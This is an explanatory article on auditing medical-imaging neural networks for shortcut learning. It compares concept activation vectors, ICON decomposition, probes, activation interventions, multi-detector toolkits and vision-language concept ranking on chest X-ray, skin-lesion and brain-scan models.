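The first medical demonstration was on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Kim and colleagues tested concepts doctors use for grading, including microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for and low for a sign that is irrelevant at that grade.

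For grade 1, the scores did not fully match medical practice. A type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade had a relatively high score. This was consistent with a known fault in the network, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

The result is plausible, but it rests on one expert's reading, and the team already knew about the grading errors. Nobody edited the aneurysms out of the photographs to see whether the grades changed. The list of concepts also included scars from laser treatment. Like a chest drain, these scars show that a patient has already been treated, so a high score for them could be a warning sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

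### Concepts measured on a scale

Contrast, blur and age vary by degree, unlike the presence of a drain. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, adapted the method to such concepts by replacing the classifier with a linear regression, which finds the direction in which the measured value rises fastest. The rest of the calculation is the same.

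They tested a network that labels small patches of breast lymph node tissue as tumour or not, with an accuracy of about 92%. For the concepts, they used 300 patches of breast tissue in which others had already outlined the cell nuclei, and measured the size, shape and texture of the nuclei. They then combined the results for each concept into one score:

- Br = *R*² × (mean of the derivatives / standard deviation of the derivatives)

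*R*² is the share of the variation in the concept that the regression captures, so a concept that the layer barely encodes gets a score near zero. Graziani and colleagues then divide all the scores by the largest absolute score, so that they lie between −1 and 1.

Higher contrast within the nuclei pushed the network towards "tumour" (TCAV 0.75, Br 0.25). This agrees with pathologists' grading system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. A texture measure called correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have related brightness, pushed the other way (TCAV 0.1, Br −1). The regression for one measure of shape was so unstable that its direction may have been random. Br for that measure was close to zero (p = 1.0), while the ordinary TCAV test gave a borderline result (p = 0.01).

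Br also has limits. Because of the final division, at least one concept always scores 1 or −1, even if the network hardly relies on any of them. A tiny effect that is almost the same in every image also produces a high ratio of mean to standard deviation, so Br, like TCAV, doesn't measure how large an effect is.

### When the vector points the wrong way

A probe can be excellent at detecting a concept and still give a poor CAV. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates the problem with two features of brain scans, and the same arithmetic applies to X-rays. Let *t* be 1 for an X-ray with a drain and 0 for one without, and let *n* be noise unrelated to drains, such as small differences in exposure. Suppose the two activations are:

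- first activation = *t* − *n*
- second activation = *n*

Adding the two activations cancels the noise and gives *t* exactly, so the best probe weights them equally and its CAV points along (1, 1). But inserting a drain changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees from the CAV. An X-ray with the gradient (−1, 2) would count towards the TCAV score when it shouldn't, because the derivative is positive along the CAV but negative along the true direction.

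Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a remedy based on covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Writing *a* for the list of activations:

- *v* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

In the example, the second activation has no covariance with the drain, so the formula gives the correct result, (1, 0). For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula amounts to subtracting the average activations of the images without it from the average activations of the images with it.

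To test this, Pahde and colleagues needed to know the true direction. They added timestamps to skin images, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon-like birds with interchangeable parts, so that they could compare the activations for the same image with and without the concept. In a standard network with 13 convolutional layers, the covariance-based CAVs were closer to the true direction at every layer on all three datasets, but the classifiers were better at telling which images contained the concept.

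The bird images also provided a test of TCAV. Each class could be identified by only one part, such as the wings or the beak, so a network had to rely on that part, and that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with the covariance-based CAVs, but in only one with CAVs from classifiers.

A sensible audit would use a classifier to test whether a layer encodes the presence of a chest drain, and a covariance-based direction to test whether the model relies on it. The covariance adjustment removes only noise that is unrelated to the concept. If the X-rays with drains also show more collapsed lungs than those without, the difference between the two groups' average activations will reflect both the drains and the collapsed lungs.

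### Layer, company and position

Nicolson and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) examined three properties of CAVs that can mislead an auditor. They used everyday photographs and a set of artificial images of coloured shapes, in which they controlled which features defined each class.

CAVs for the same concept can give contradictory results at different layers. In a network trained on artificial images of shapes, probes recognised every shape at every layer with an accuracy above 93%. Yet judging by the TCAV scores, a cross made the class "solid red squares" more likely at one layer and less likely at another. At least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest for 23% of the pairs of concept and class in the artificial images, and for 14% in the photographs. An auditor would miss these contradictions by testing only one layer, and could hide them by testing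 many and reporting only the convenient result.

A CAV can also be entangled, which means that it partly represents a second concept. In one version of the artificial images, only triangles could be red. The TCAV scores then made red look important for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of its definition. Nicolson and colleagues think the network didn't use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. That argument isn't conclusive, since a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. The TCAV scores alone couldn't show whether the network used red. Auditors can look for entanglement by measuring the angle between the CAVs of different concepts.

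The third property is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. If the striped objects are all on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". Likewise, if an auditor's example X-rays all have a drain in the right lung, the auditor could miss a model's reliance on drains in the left lung. Nicolson and colleagues reveal this bias by mapping how strongly each region of the image contributes to the CAV. The dependence is harmless, and may even be useful, for a marker that is always in the same corner.

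### Rulers and moles

They then applied these checks to melanoma, following the design of an earlier skin cancer study. Their network had an AUC of 0.91. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They fitted each CAV with 70 images of the concept and repeated the fit with 30 different sets of random images.

The probes for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The probes for possible shortcuts were 80 to 90% accurate, perhaps because a ruler is easier to recognise than an irregular streak.

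Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores matched medical knowledge. Irregular features had high scores for malignant moles, and the results were similar across layers. But the CAVs fitted with the better comparison images failed a basic check, because those for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The researchers suspect this happened because both were fitted with the same comparison images.

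The CAVs for the possible shortcuts were sounder, but the results were still weak. Some evidence suggested that the network was sensitive to dark corners. Results from one layer suggested that rulers made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, and results from a later layer suggested the opposite, although the two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the probe more accurate but hardly corrected that imbalance.

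So after a careful audit with accurate probes and repeated runs, it was still unclear whether the network relied on rulers. Adding rulers to images and removing them, as Weng and colleagues did, tests the same question without choosing a layer.

### What an audit needs

A concept audit needs a trained model and an audit set of held-out images labeled for each concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) note in *ICON decomposition* that probes and CAVs require neither retraining nor the original training data. That makes them far more practical for a hospital than shortcut testing.

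TCAV needs gradients as well as activations, so a hospital that buys a closed product can't run it unless the maker cooperates. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) discusses an alternative called MA-MONET, which looks for links between visible features and a model's outputs. MA-MONET works on closed products, but it can flag a feature the model doesn't use if that feature tends to appear with one the model does use. CAVs can produce false positives for a similar reason.

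Labels are often the harder requirement to meet. Rane and colleagues point out that concept labels in medicine often exist for only a few hundred samples. Some newer methods reduce the labelling work. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) describes one that needs no labelled concept images.

The mix of images matters as well as their number. For the chest drain, the audit set should include patients with and without a collapsed lung, and each group should include patients with and without a drain. If the auditor fits the CAV to equal numbers of images from all four groups, collapsed lungs are equally common in images with and without drains, so the CAV is less likely to represent a collapsed lung. Images of patients with a drain but no collapsed lung will usually be the scarcest.

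## Does a concept found inside a model mean that the model uses it?

A probe can appear to detect a concept in a layer that doesn't encode it. Suppose an audit set contains 500 melanomas and 500 benign moles, and 90% of the melanomas but 10% of the benign moles have ink markings on the surrounding skin. Suppose also that the layer encodes the diagnosis perfectly and nothing else. A probe trained to detect markings can then do no better than guess "marked" for every melanoma and "unmarked" for every benign mole, but it will still be right 90% of the time.

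| Images | Number | Probe's guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, marked | 450 | Marked | 450 |
| Melanoma, unmarked | 50 | Marked | 0 |
| Benign, marked | 50 | Unmarked | 0 |
| Benign, unmarked | 450 | Unmarked | 450 |

The probe is right for 900 of the 1,000 images, or 90%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Testing it on new images doesn't expose the problem if they contain the same mix. Even if the layer gets the diagnosis right only 90% of the time, the probe still reaches 82% accuracy, provided the layer's errors are unrelated to ink.

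TCAV fails in the same way. The CAV for markings would point along the only direction the layer has, from benign to malignant. A small step in that direction raises the melanoma score of every image, so markings would get a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible. A covariance-based CAV would point the same way, because markings and diagnosis vary together.

If half the images in each class had markings, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50% and the false alarm would disappear. But an auditor can balance only a few concepts at a time. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, and many important medical concepts, such as age, income and blood pressure, are correlated.

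### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues designed ICON decomposition for audit sets that nobody can balance. For each concept, it estimates the share of the variation in a layer's activations that the concept accounts for, after allowing for the other concepts and the diagnosis. The auditor first puts all the variables on a common scale and then takes three steps:

1. Partial least squares. The software looks for a weighted mix of neurons and a weighted mix of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible across the images. The diagnosis counts as one of the concepts. The software then subtracts what this pair of mixes accounts for and searches for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% to the total association.
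2. Sequential allocation. Within each pair, the software ranks the concepts by their weight in the mix. The first concept gets credit for all the variation in the neurons' mix that it can explain. The second gets credit only for what it explains beyond the first, and so on down the list.
3. Unexplained share. The software adds up each concept's credit over all the pairs and divides it by the layer's total variance. Whatever is left over is variation that no concept on the list explains.

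The results for a layer always add up to 1:

- sum of all the concepts' shares + unexplained share = 1

In the skin-markings example, the correlation between markings and diagnosis is 0.8. If the layer encodes only the diagnosis, markings taken alone would still seem to explain 64% of its variance (0.8 squared). ICON ranks the diagnosis first, and because the diagnosis explains all the variance, markings get zero. If the layer encoded only the markings, the reverse would happen.

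This rule can make a serious shortcut look minor when a model uses both the diagnosis and the ink. Suppose a layer adds the two signals and gives the diagnosis very slightly more weight. The diagnosis then ranks first and is credited with about 90% of the variance, which leaves about 10% for ink, although the layer depends on the two almost equally. With a balanced audit set, each would get about half. Rane and colleagues chose the rule because it reduces false alarms, but they acknowledge that variance shared by correlated concepts cannot be uniquely assigned to one of them.

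### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes and two kinds of CAV, on simulated images of coloured shapes. Because they generated the images, they could vary one cause at a time and measure how much each layer responded. Of their 100 concepts, 15 affected the image, and the other 85 should have scored zero. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error in the table is the share of importance a method assigned to the wrong concepts.

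| Layer | Error of ICON | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The probes behaved as the skin-marking calculation predicts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them barely changed. ICON also needed fewer labelled images. Its error levelled off at about 250, whereas the next-best method needed about 5,000 to match it at the penultimate layer.

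Part of the probes' and CAVs' error comes from a difference in units, because the true values were shares of variance, which probes and CAVs don't measure. The best of the other methods in the table were forms of regression that do measure shares of variance, so the comparison with them is fair.

The output matters most for judging whether a model relies on a concept, because a network can encode something in one layer and discard it in the next. In these simulations, 13 concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome made up 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, and only 1% to 2% at the output. A large ICON share in a hidden layer is therefore evidence that the model encodes the concept, but the auditor has to follow the concept through to the output to learn whether the model relies on it.

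At the model's output, ordinary regression did as well as ICON. The regression predicts the model's score from the concepts and measures how much worse the prediction gets when one concept is left out. It needs the scores and the concept labels but no activations, so a hospital could try it on a closed product that reports a score for each image.

The next test used 24,536 real photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained ten networks on the results. The more often the lens appeared with melanoma in training, the more accuracy the networks gained from it, up to 7 percentage points. ICON's measure of the lens's importance at the output also rose, from about 0% to 43% of the variance explained by the listed concepts.

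They then audited the network trained on images without the lens, using image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it more as the correlation rose, up to 12%. An equal split among the 18 concepts on the list (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses) would give each about 5.6%. The two CAV methods also gave the lens high scores, which rose and fell from one audit set to the next.

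A second false-alarm test used a timestamp that appeared in no training images but often accompanied the lens in the audit set. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The covariance-based CAV gave it about 9%, and the original kind of CAV gave it from 0.5% to 11%.

These results show that ICON resists false alarms on strongly correlated data. They are weaker evidence about missed shortcuts, because Rane and colleagues used images where the lens's correlation with melanoma was only 0.30 to audit the ten networks that had learned the lens to different degrees. A harder test would be to audit those networks on images where the correlation is strong, since sequential allocation could then credit the diagnosis with variance that comes from the lens. Rane and colleagues also assumed that a network can't depend on an artifact it has never seen. Such a network can't have learned the artifact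 as a shortcut, but an unfamiliar object might still change its score.

Rane and colleagues designed ICON and ran all these comparisons themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Other groups can repeat the work because the code is public.

### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two brain-scan models whose shortcuts, if any, were unknown. The first distinguished middle-aged and older people who binge drink at least weekly from those who never do. It was right 60.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which might suggest that binge drinking changes the brain slightly.

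ICON attributed more of the model's output to sex than to any other concept. Binge drinking explained almost none of the variation that remained after accounting for sex. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking as well, so an auditor couldn't have used it to tell which of them mattered.

To check this, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on a similar number of people, chosen so that sex was no longer correlated with binge drinking. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing was gone. In the first group, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23, so guessing from sex alone would have been right about 61% of the time, and the first network did no better. The new network's remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak sign of drinking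 or, with about 1,200 test participants, partly from luck.

The second model estimated a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope that the gap between estimated and actual age reveals accelerated ageing, but that gap would be misleading if the estimate depended on the scanner or on social circumstances. In ICON's analysis, actual age accounted for about 77% of the variation in the estimates and the other 30 concepts for less than 1%, while about 22% remained unexplained.

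The 77% mostly reflects the model's accuracy, because accurate age estimates must vary with age. Sequential allocation would credit age first even if the model had inferred age from something else. Rane and colleagues therefore ran two more checks on the eight concepts that ICON or the probe ranked highest after age.

The first was an out-of-distribution test, which measures performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. For each concept, they drew two groups of people with the same age distribution. In one group the concept kept its usual correlation with age, and in the other they removed that correlation. A model that used the concept as a proxy for age should make larger errors in the second group.

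The second was a conditional independence test. They predicted both the model's estimate and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then tested whether the two sets of prediction errors were correlated. If the errors are correlated, the estimate depends on the concept in a way that age and the other concepts don't explain.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error without the link to age (years) | Dependence beyond age and the other concepts |
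|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | Test not possible | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | Test not possible | No |

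None of the six measured changes in error was statistically significant, and the largest was 25 days. The conditional independence test showed a dependence for exactly the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. Both results favour ICON over the probe, which had ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highest.

The evidence has gaps, though. The out-of-distribution test was impossible for employment status, the probe's leading candidate for a shortcut, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people. In the other test, blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold for significance (p = 0.0065, against a limit of 0.0063). It is also not always a fault for a model to depend on a concept. Alcohol may change the brain itself, and if it does, users would want the model to give heavy drinkers a higher age estimate.

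Rane and colleagues name three limits of ICON:

- It assumes that a layer encodes concepts along straight directions, and it can underrate those encoded in a more complicated way.
- It can't identify a shortcut that is missing from the auditor's list. A large unexplained share is a warning, but a missing concept and a complicated encoding produce the same warning. In the skin-cancer networks, the listed concepts left about 80% or more of every hidden layer unexplained.
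- It only observes correlations in the audit set and changes nothing, so they advise confirming its findings with targeted tests.

### Comparing weights and comparing maps

Other researchers have tried to measure use without listing every concept. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), by a group in Denmark, looks at a network's last step, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained a network to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They then froze it and trained a probe to identify the scanner from the same activations. If the two tasks use the same information, the researchers reasoned, their weights should point in similar directions. They measured this with the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, after discarding directions in which the activations hardly vary:

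- cosine = (*w*₁ · *w*₂) / (length of *w*₁ × length of *w*₂)

The probe identified the scanner well, with an AUC of 0.914, but the cosines were close to zero. The cosines rose when the researchers rearranged the training data so that most images of each body part came from one scanner. They rose most in a network trained to predict the body part and the scanner together.

The group then examined an existing model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The model's weights were moderately aligned with those of the probe for cervical length, a recognised risk factor, and only weakly with those of the probe for the scanner. They were also strongly aligned with those of the probe for birth weight, but the researchers dismissed this result because that probe performed poorly (AUC 0.61), which makes its direction unreliable.

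A model can depend on the scanner even when the cosine is zero. In the earlier example of two activations, *t* − *n* and *n*, suppose that *t* is now the scanner and *n* is noise. The best probe for the scanner has the weights (1, 1). A diagnostic model with the weights (1, −1) has a cosine of zero with that probe, but its score is *t* − 2*n*, which changes whenever the scanner changes. The method can therefore miss a shortcut for the same reason that a classifier's CAV can point the wrong way. Taking the dot product of the model's weights and the covariance-based direction, (1, 0), would reveal the dependence.

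Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, compares maps instead of weights. The maps come from the audited model, a sex predictor and a disease network trained on balanced data. OSCAR's main measure is a partial correlation between the audited model's and the sex predictor's rankings of image regions. It removes from both rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, then correlates what remains.

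*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* also reports probe results for the same networks, which show the difference between encoding a concept and using it. One network was trained on chest X-rays in which almost all the patients with pleural effusion were of one sex and almost all those without it were of the other. Another was trained on a balanced set. A probe could read sex from the biased network with an AUC of 0.924 and from the balanced one with an AUC of 0.909, so an auditor with only a probe would have judged them about equally risky. But the biased network was right for only about 26% of patients in the group where it did worst. Its partial correlation with the sex predictor was about 0.9, and this fell towards zero as the researchers rebalanced the training data.

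The contrast was weaker in a second network design, where the probe's AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758 as the data became more balanced. OSCAR also requires an auditor to train two extra networks on suitable data that records patients' sex. The images have to line up with one another, and the importance maps have to reflect what the networks actually use.

### Changing the activations

An auditor can test more directly whether a model uses a concept by altering that concept inside the network and checking whether the output changes. Rane and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which removing a property that a probe could detect often did not change the predictions.

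In *Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026), a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Gröbner, Arnold and Clement applied this idea to images. They used software to find visual patterns that a network had learned as shortcuts, then looked for them in a network trained without the bias. The second network still represented the patterns distinctly. They predicted the label again when the test data contained the old correlation, just as skin markings do in the calculation at the start of this section. Intervention distinguished use from presence, since weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them.

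Where the auditor intervenes also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied networks that classify birds and cars partly by their backgrounds. They ran each network on an image with the misleading feature and on a matching image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the feature's location with those from the second image, and calculated how much of the feature's effect this undid:

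- share undone = (score with the feature − score after the replacement) / (score with the feature − score without the feature)

The replacement undid most of the effect in early layers. It undid little in later layers, because information about the feature had spread to other parts of the network. An auditor who replaced the activations around a chest drain in a late layer and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model ignored drains. Wang and Lu also cite research on object-counting networks, in which the layers where a probe can read information are not always the layers where the network uses it.

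This kind of test needs a clean image without the feature, which Wang and Lu had because their pictures were composites of separate objects and backgrounds. For a chest X-ray, the auditor would need an image editor, with all the problems described earlier. Once a good edited image exists, running the whole model on it already shows whether the output depends on the drain. The replacement also shows where in the network that dependence arises.

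### When several detectors examine the same model

*ShortKit-ML* tested whether running many detectors is more reliable than running one. It searched for traces of sex, age and race in the final activations of networks given chest X-rays from two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It used 13 detectors, including probes, clustering, statistical tests and fairness measures.

| Attribute | Detectors that raised an alarm, CheXpert | Detectors that raised an alarm, MIMIC-CXR |
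|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6 to 8 of 13 | 5 to 6 of 13 |
| Age | 6 to 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Race | 6 to 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Three of the 13 detectors always raised an alarm on simulated data that contained no shortcut, so agreement among about half the detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. Without those three, the counts fall to between 2 and 5 of 10. A fourth detector also always raised a false alarm when each simulated image had 512 activations, and at least one of the chest X-ray networks produced 768. Another five never raised an alarm in either full collection, which leaves only a few detectors whose results could inform an auditor.

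The linear probes found sex in 9 of the 11 combinations of network and collection, and never found age or race. *ShortKit-ML* suggests that the networks encode sex along a simple direction and race in a more scattered way, so an audit that used only linear probes could miss that a model encodes race. That is plausible, but the paper's other evidence that networks encode race comes partly from the detectors that raise false alarms.

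Every detector also gave the same result for age as for race in every network. The developers attribute this to the fixed thresholds that turn each measurement into a yes or no. Two quite different signals can both fall just above the same threshold, so a count of alarms would not show the difference.

Counting how many detectors agree can still help if the threshold is high enough. In simulations with 12 of the detectors, requiring at least seven to agree eliminated false alarms and still caught shortcuts of moderate strength. But an auditor who applied that rule would have failed most of the CheXpert networks and cleared every network on the full MIMIC-CXR collection, where no result reached seven. Seven detectors did agree about sex among the MIMIC-CXR patients with pleural effusion, so the audit's outcome can also depend on which patients the auditor includes.

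Agreement among detectors that a model encodes a concept also isn't evidence that the model relies on it, as the developers caution. If all 13 detectors had flagged sex, the auditor would still need to test whether the diagnosis changes with the patient's sex.

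## Can a concept audit find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A TCAV audit scores only the concepts for which the auditor has collected example images, so an auditor who doesn't suspect drains gets no score for them. The audit could still reveal a problem if reliance on drains distorted the other scores, but it revealed none in the most direct test of that possibility.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

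In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the data they used to train models. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, and another was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The researchers altered the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children just before puberty, by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

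They then checked that each model really relied on the planted feature. They took images without the feature that the model had put in another class, added the feature, and counted how many switched:

- spurious score = (images that switch to the altered class when the feature is added) / (all images tested)

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly, but they leave out models that rely on a shortcut only moderately, which are probably more common in hospitals.

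For the hand X-rays, the clinical concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, including the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each concept 100 times and compared the TCAV scores of faulty and sound models.

| What the auditor tests | Tag | Stripe | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted feature | Detected | Detected | Not detected |
| Only the clinical concepts | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

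The bottom row describes an auditor who doesn't suspect the shortcut. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the clinical concepts' scores in faulty models from their scores in sound ones. A model that has learned to treat a tag as proof of one growth stage still needs the wrist and fingers to classify X-rays without a tag, so its response to those features may hardly change.

The blur is more worrying, because TCAV missed it even when the researchers tested for it.

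Heat maps highlighted the tag in faulty models, but often highlighted it in sound models too. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms, so a high TCAV score for a tag is better evidence of a shortcut than a bright patch on a heat map. But TCAV can only reveal the shortcut if someone thinks to test for the tag.

### What 200 people made of the results

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether a model was fit for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, TCAV scores or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

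| What participants saw | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Uninformed participants with any of the three explanations gave it a neutral 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious without helping them find the fault.

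The evidence for TCAV is also weaker than the median rating of 2 suggests. TCAV users rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had been warned, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. Some of their rejection of the faulty model may therefore reflect general wariness, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it does.

The models in this part of the study classified dog breeds, and the participants were not chosen for being clinicians. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice an odd concept score that someone outside the field would ignore, but the tag and stripes were also easier to see than many real shortcuts. The study therefore doesn't measure how often doctors would miss a shortcut.

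### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations. The comparison uses different similarity measures for heat maps and concept scores, so the results aren't on one scale, and they can also be hard to interpret. In a simple test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, while a perfect set scored 1.

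Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple geometric shapes for each of three planted features (a small square, a stripe and noise). They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to distinguish faulty models from sound ones. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and guessing would give 0.5.

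| Type of explanation | Scores on flat shapes | Scores on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

Every type of explanation contained some information about the fault. Concept extraction usually provided the least, although the method was not TCAV and the images were not medical. For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could recognise a faulty model from its heat maps almost perfectly, even on images that lacked the planted feature and came from a class unrelated to it, though a person would have seen nothing wrong in those maps.

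This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier wasn't given the feature to look for, but it was trained on 70 models with the same fault. An auditor who could train 70 models on a particular shortcut would already know what it was. The experiment therefore shows that the shortcut leaves a trace, but not how anyone would find it in a single purchased model.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, were more optimistic, and they used chest X-rays. They trained models to recognise an enlarged heart after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0% and 100% of the X-rays with the condition. They compared six ways of making heat maps. Two did best:

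- SHAP hides parts of the image in different combinations and estimates how much each part contributes to the score.
- Attri-Net is a diagnostic network in its own right. It first produces a map for each disease and then computes the diagnosis from the map.

SHAP highlighted the tag very well but did poorly on the vertical lines. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results, but it can't explain an existing conventional model. A hospital examining a finished product would have to use SHAP or a similar method.

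Sun and colleagues conclude that both methods can reliably identify faulty behaviour. However, their main score is the share of the planted feature's pixels that fall within the top 10% of highlighted pixels, which they can calculate only if they know where the feature is. They also scored only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added or removed the feature, which again requires knowing what it is. The experiment therefore tests whether a map highlights the right place, not whether someone unaware of the feature would recognise it as a problem. The researchers leave tests with people to future work and call them the ultimate assessment.

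### Testing twenty thousand words

If an audit finds only the concepts on its list, one remedy is a much longer list. But each concept needs example images, and nobody can collect X-rays for thousands of concepts by hand. A vision-language model can do this instead. It has learned from captioned pictures to represent both images and phrases as numbers in the same space, so the numbers for an X-ray of a pacemaker are close to those for the word "pacemaker". Software can then score how well any image matches any word.

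MONET, which Chanwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2024, is a vision-language model for dermatology. The MA-MONET auditing method described earlier uses it to find concepts that accompany the audited model's high scores or errors, whether or not the audited model uses those concepts.

Visual Concept Ranking, published in February 2026, uses the same kind of automatic labels but looks inside the model. It works in four steps:

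1. A vision-language model scores every image in the audit set for every word on the list.
2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the audited model's activations along which the word's score rises fastest.
3. The software calculates how quickly the model's output changes along that direction, averaged over the images. Unlike a TCAV score, this average keeps the size of the effect.
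4. The software repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose effect consistently differs from zero.

The researchers used the 20,000 most common English words and added lists of dermatological terms. With 20,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 words would pass by luck, so a word must reach a p-value below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. This threshold is less strict than it looks because the repeats all draw on the same images, and an auditor can lower the p-value by running more repeats. A tiny p-value therefore means a result is stable for this set of images, but the effect could still be small.

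Long word lists add little time to an audit. Going from 500 to 20,000 words added about eight seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds, because most of the time goes into running the audited model on the images.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* tested the method on artificial images, where the researchers could measure each feature's true effect. In the hardest test, they reversed the correlation between a misleading feature and the label from training to audit. During training, it appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones, so models learned to treat it as evidence against a positive label. In the audit set, it appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones.

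Visual Concept Ranking gave the correct direction for this feature in 92% of 60 trained models, compared with 18% for a correlation-based method like MA-MONET. Because the feature appeared alongside positive outputs, the correlation method wrongly identified it as their cause. The same could easily happen with drains at a hospital whose patients differ from the developer's. When the audit set resembled the training data, though, the correlation method did slightly better.

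The method failed on position. Its scores for "left" and "right", and for "top" and "bottom", had no significant positive relation to the true effects. A heat map would work better for a model that depends on where something appears in the image.

The words can also mislead. For hollow shapes, the researchers expected "empty" to matter, but the significant word was "loops". For stripes, it was "bars". They could easily tell which features these words referred to because they had drawn the images. An auditor with a real model would have to look at the images that best match each word and guess what they have in common.

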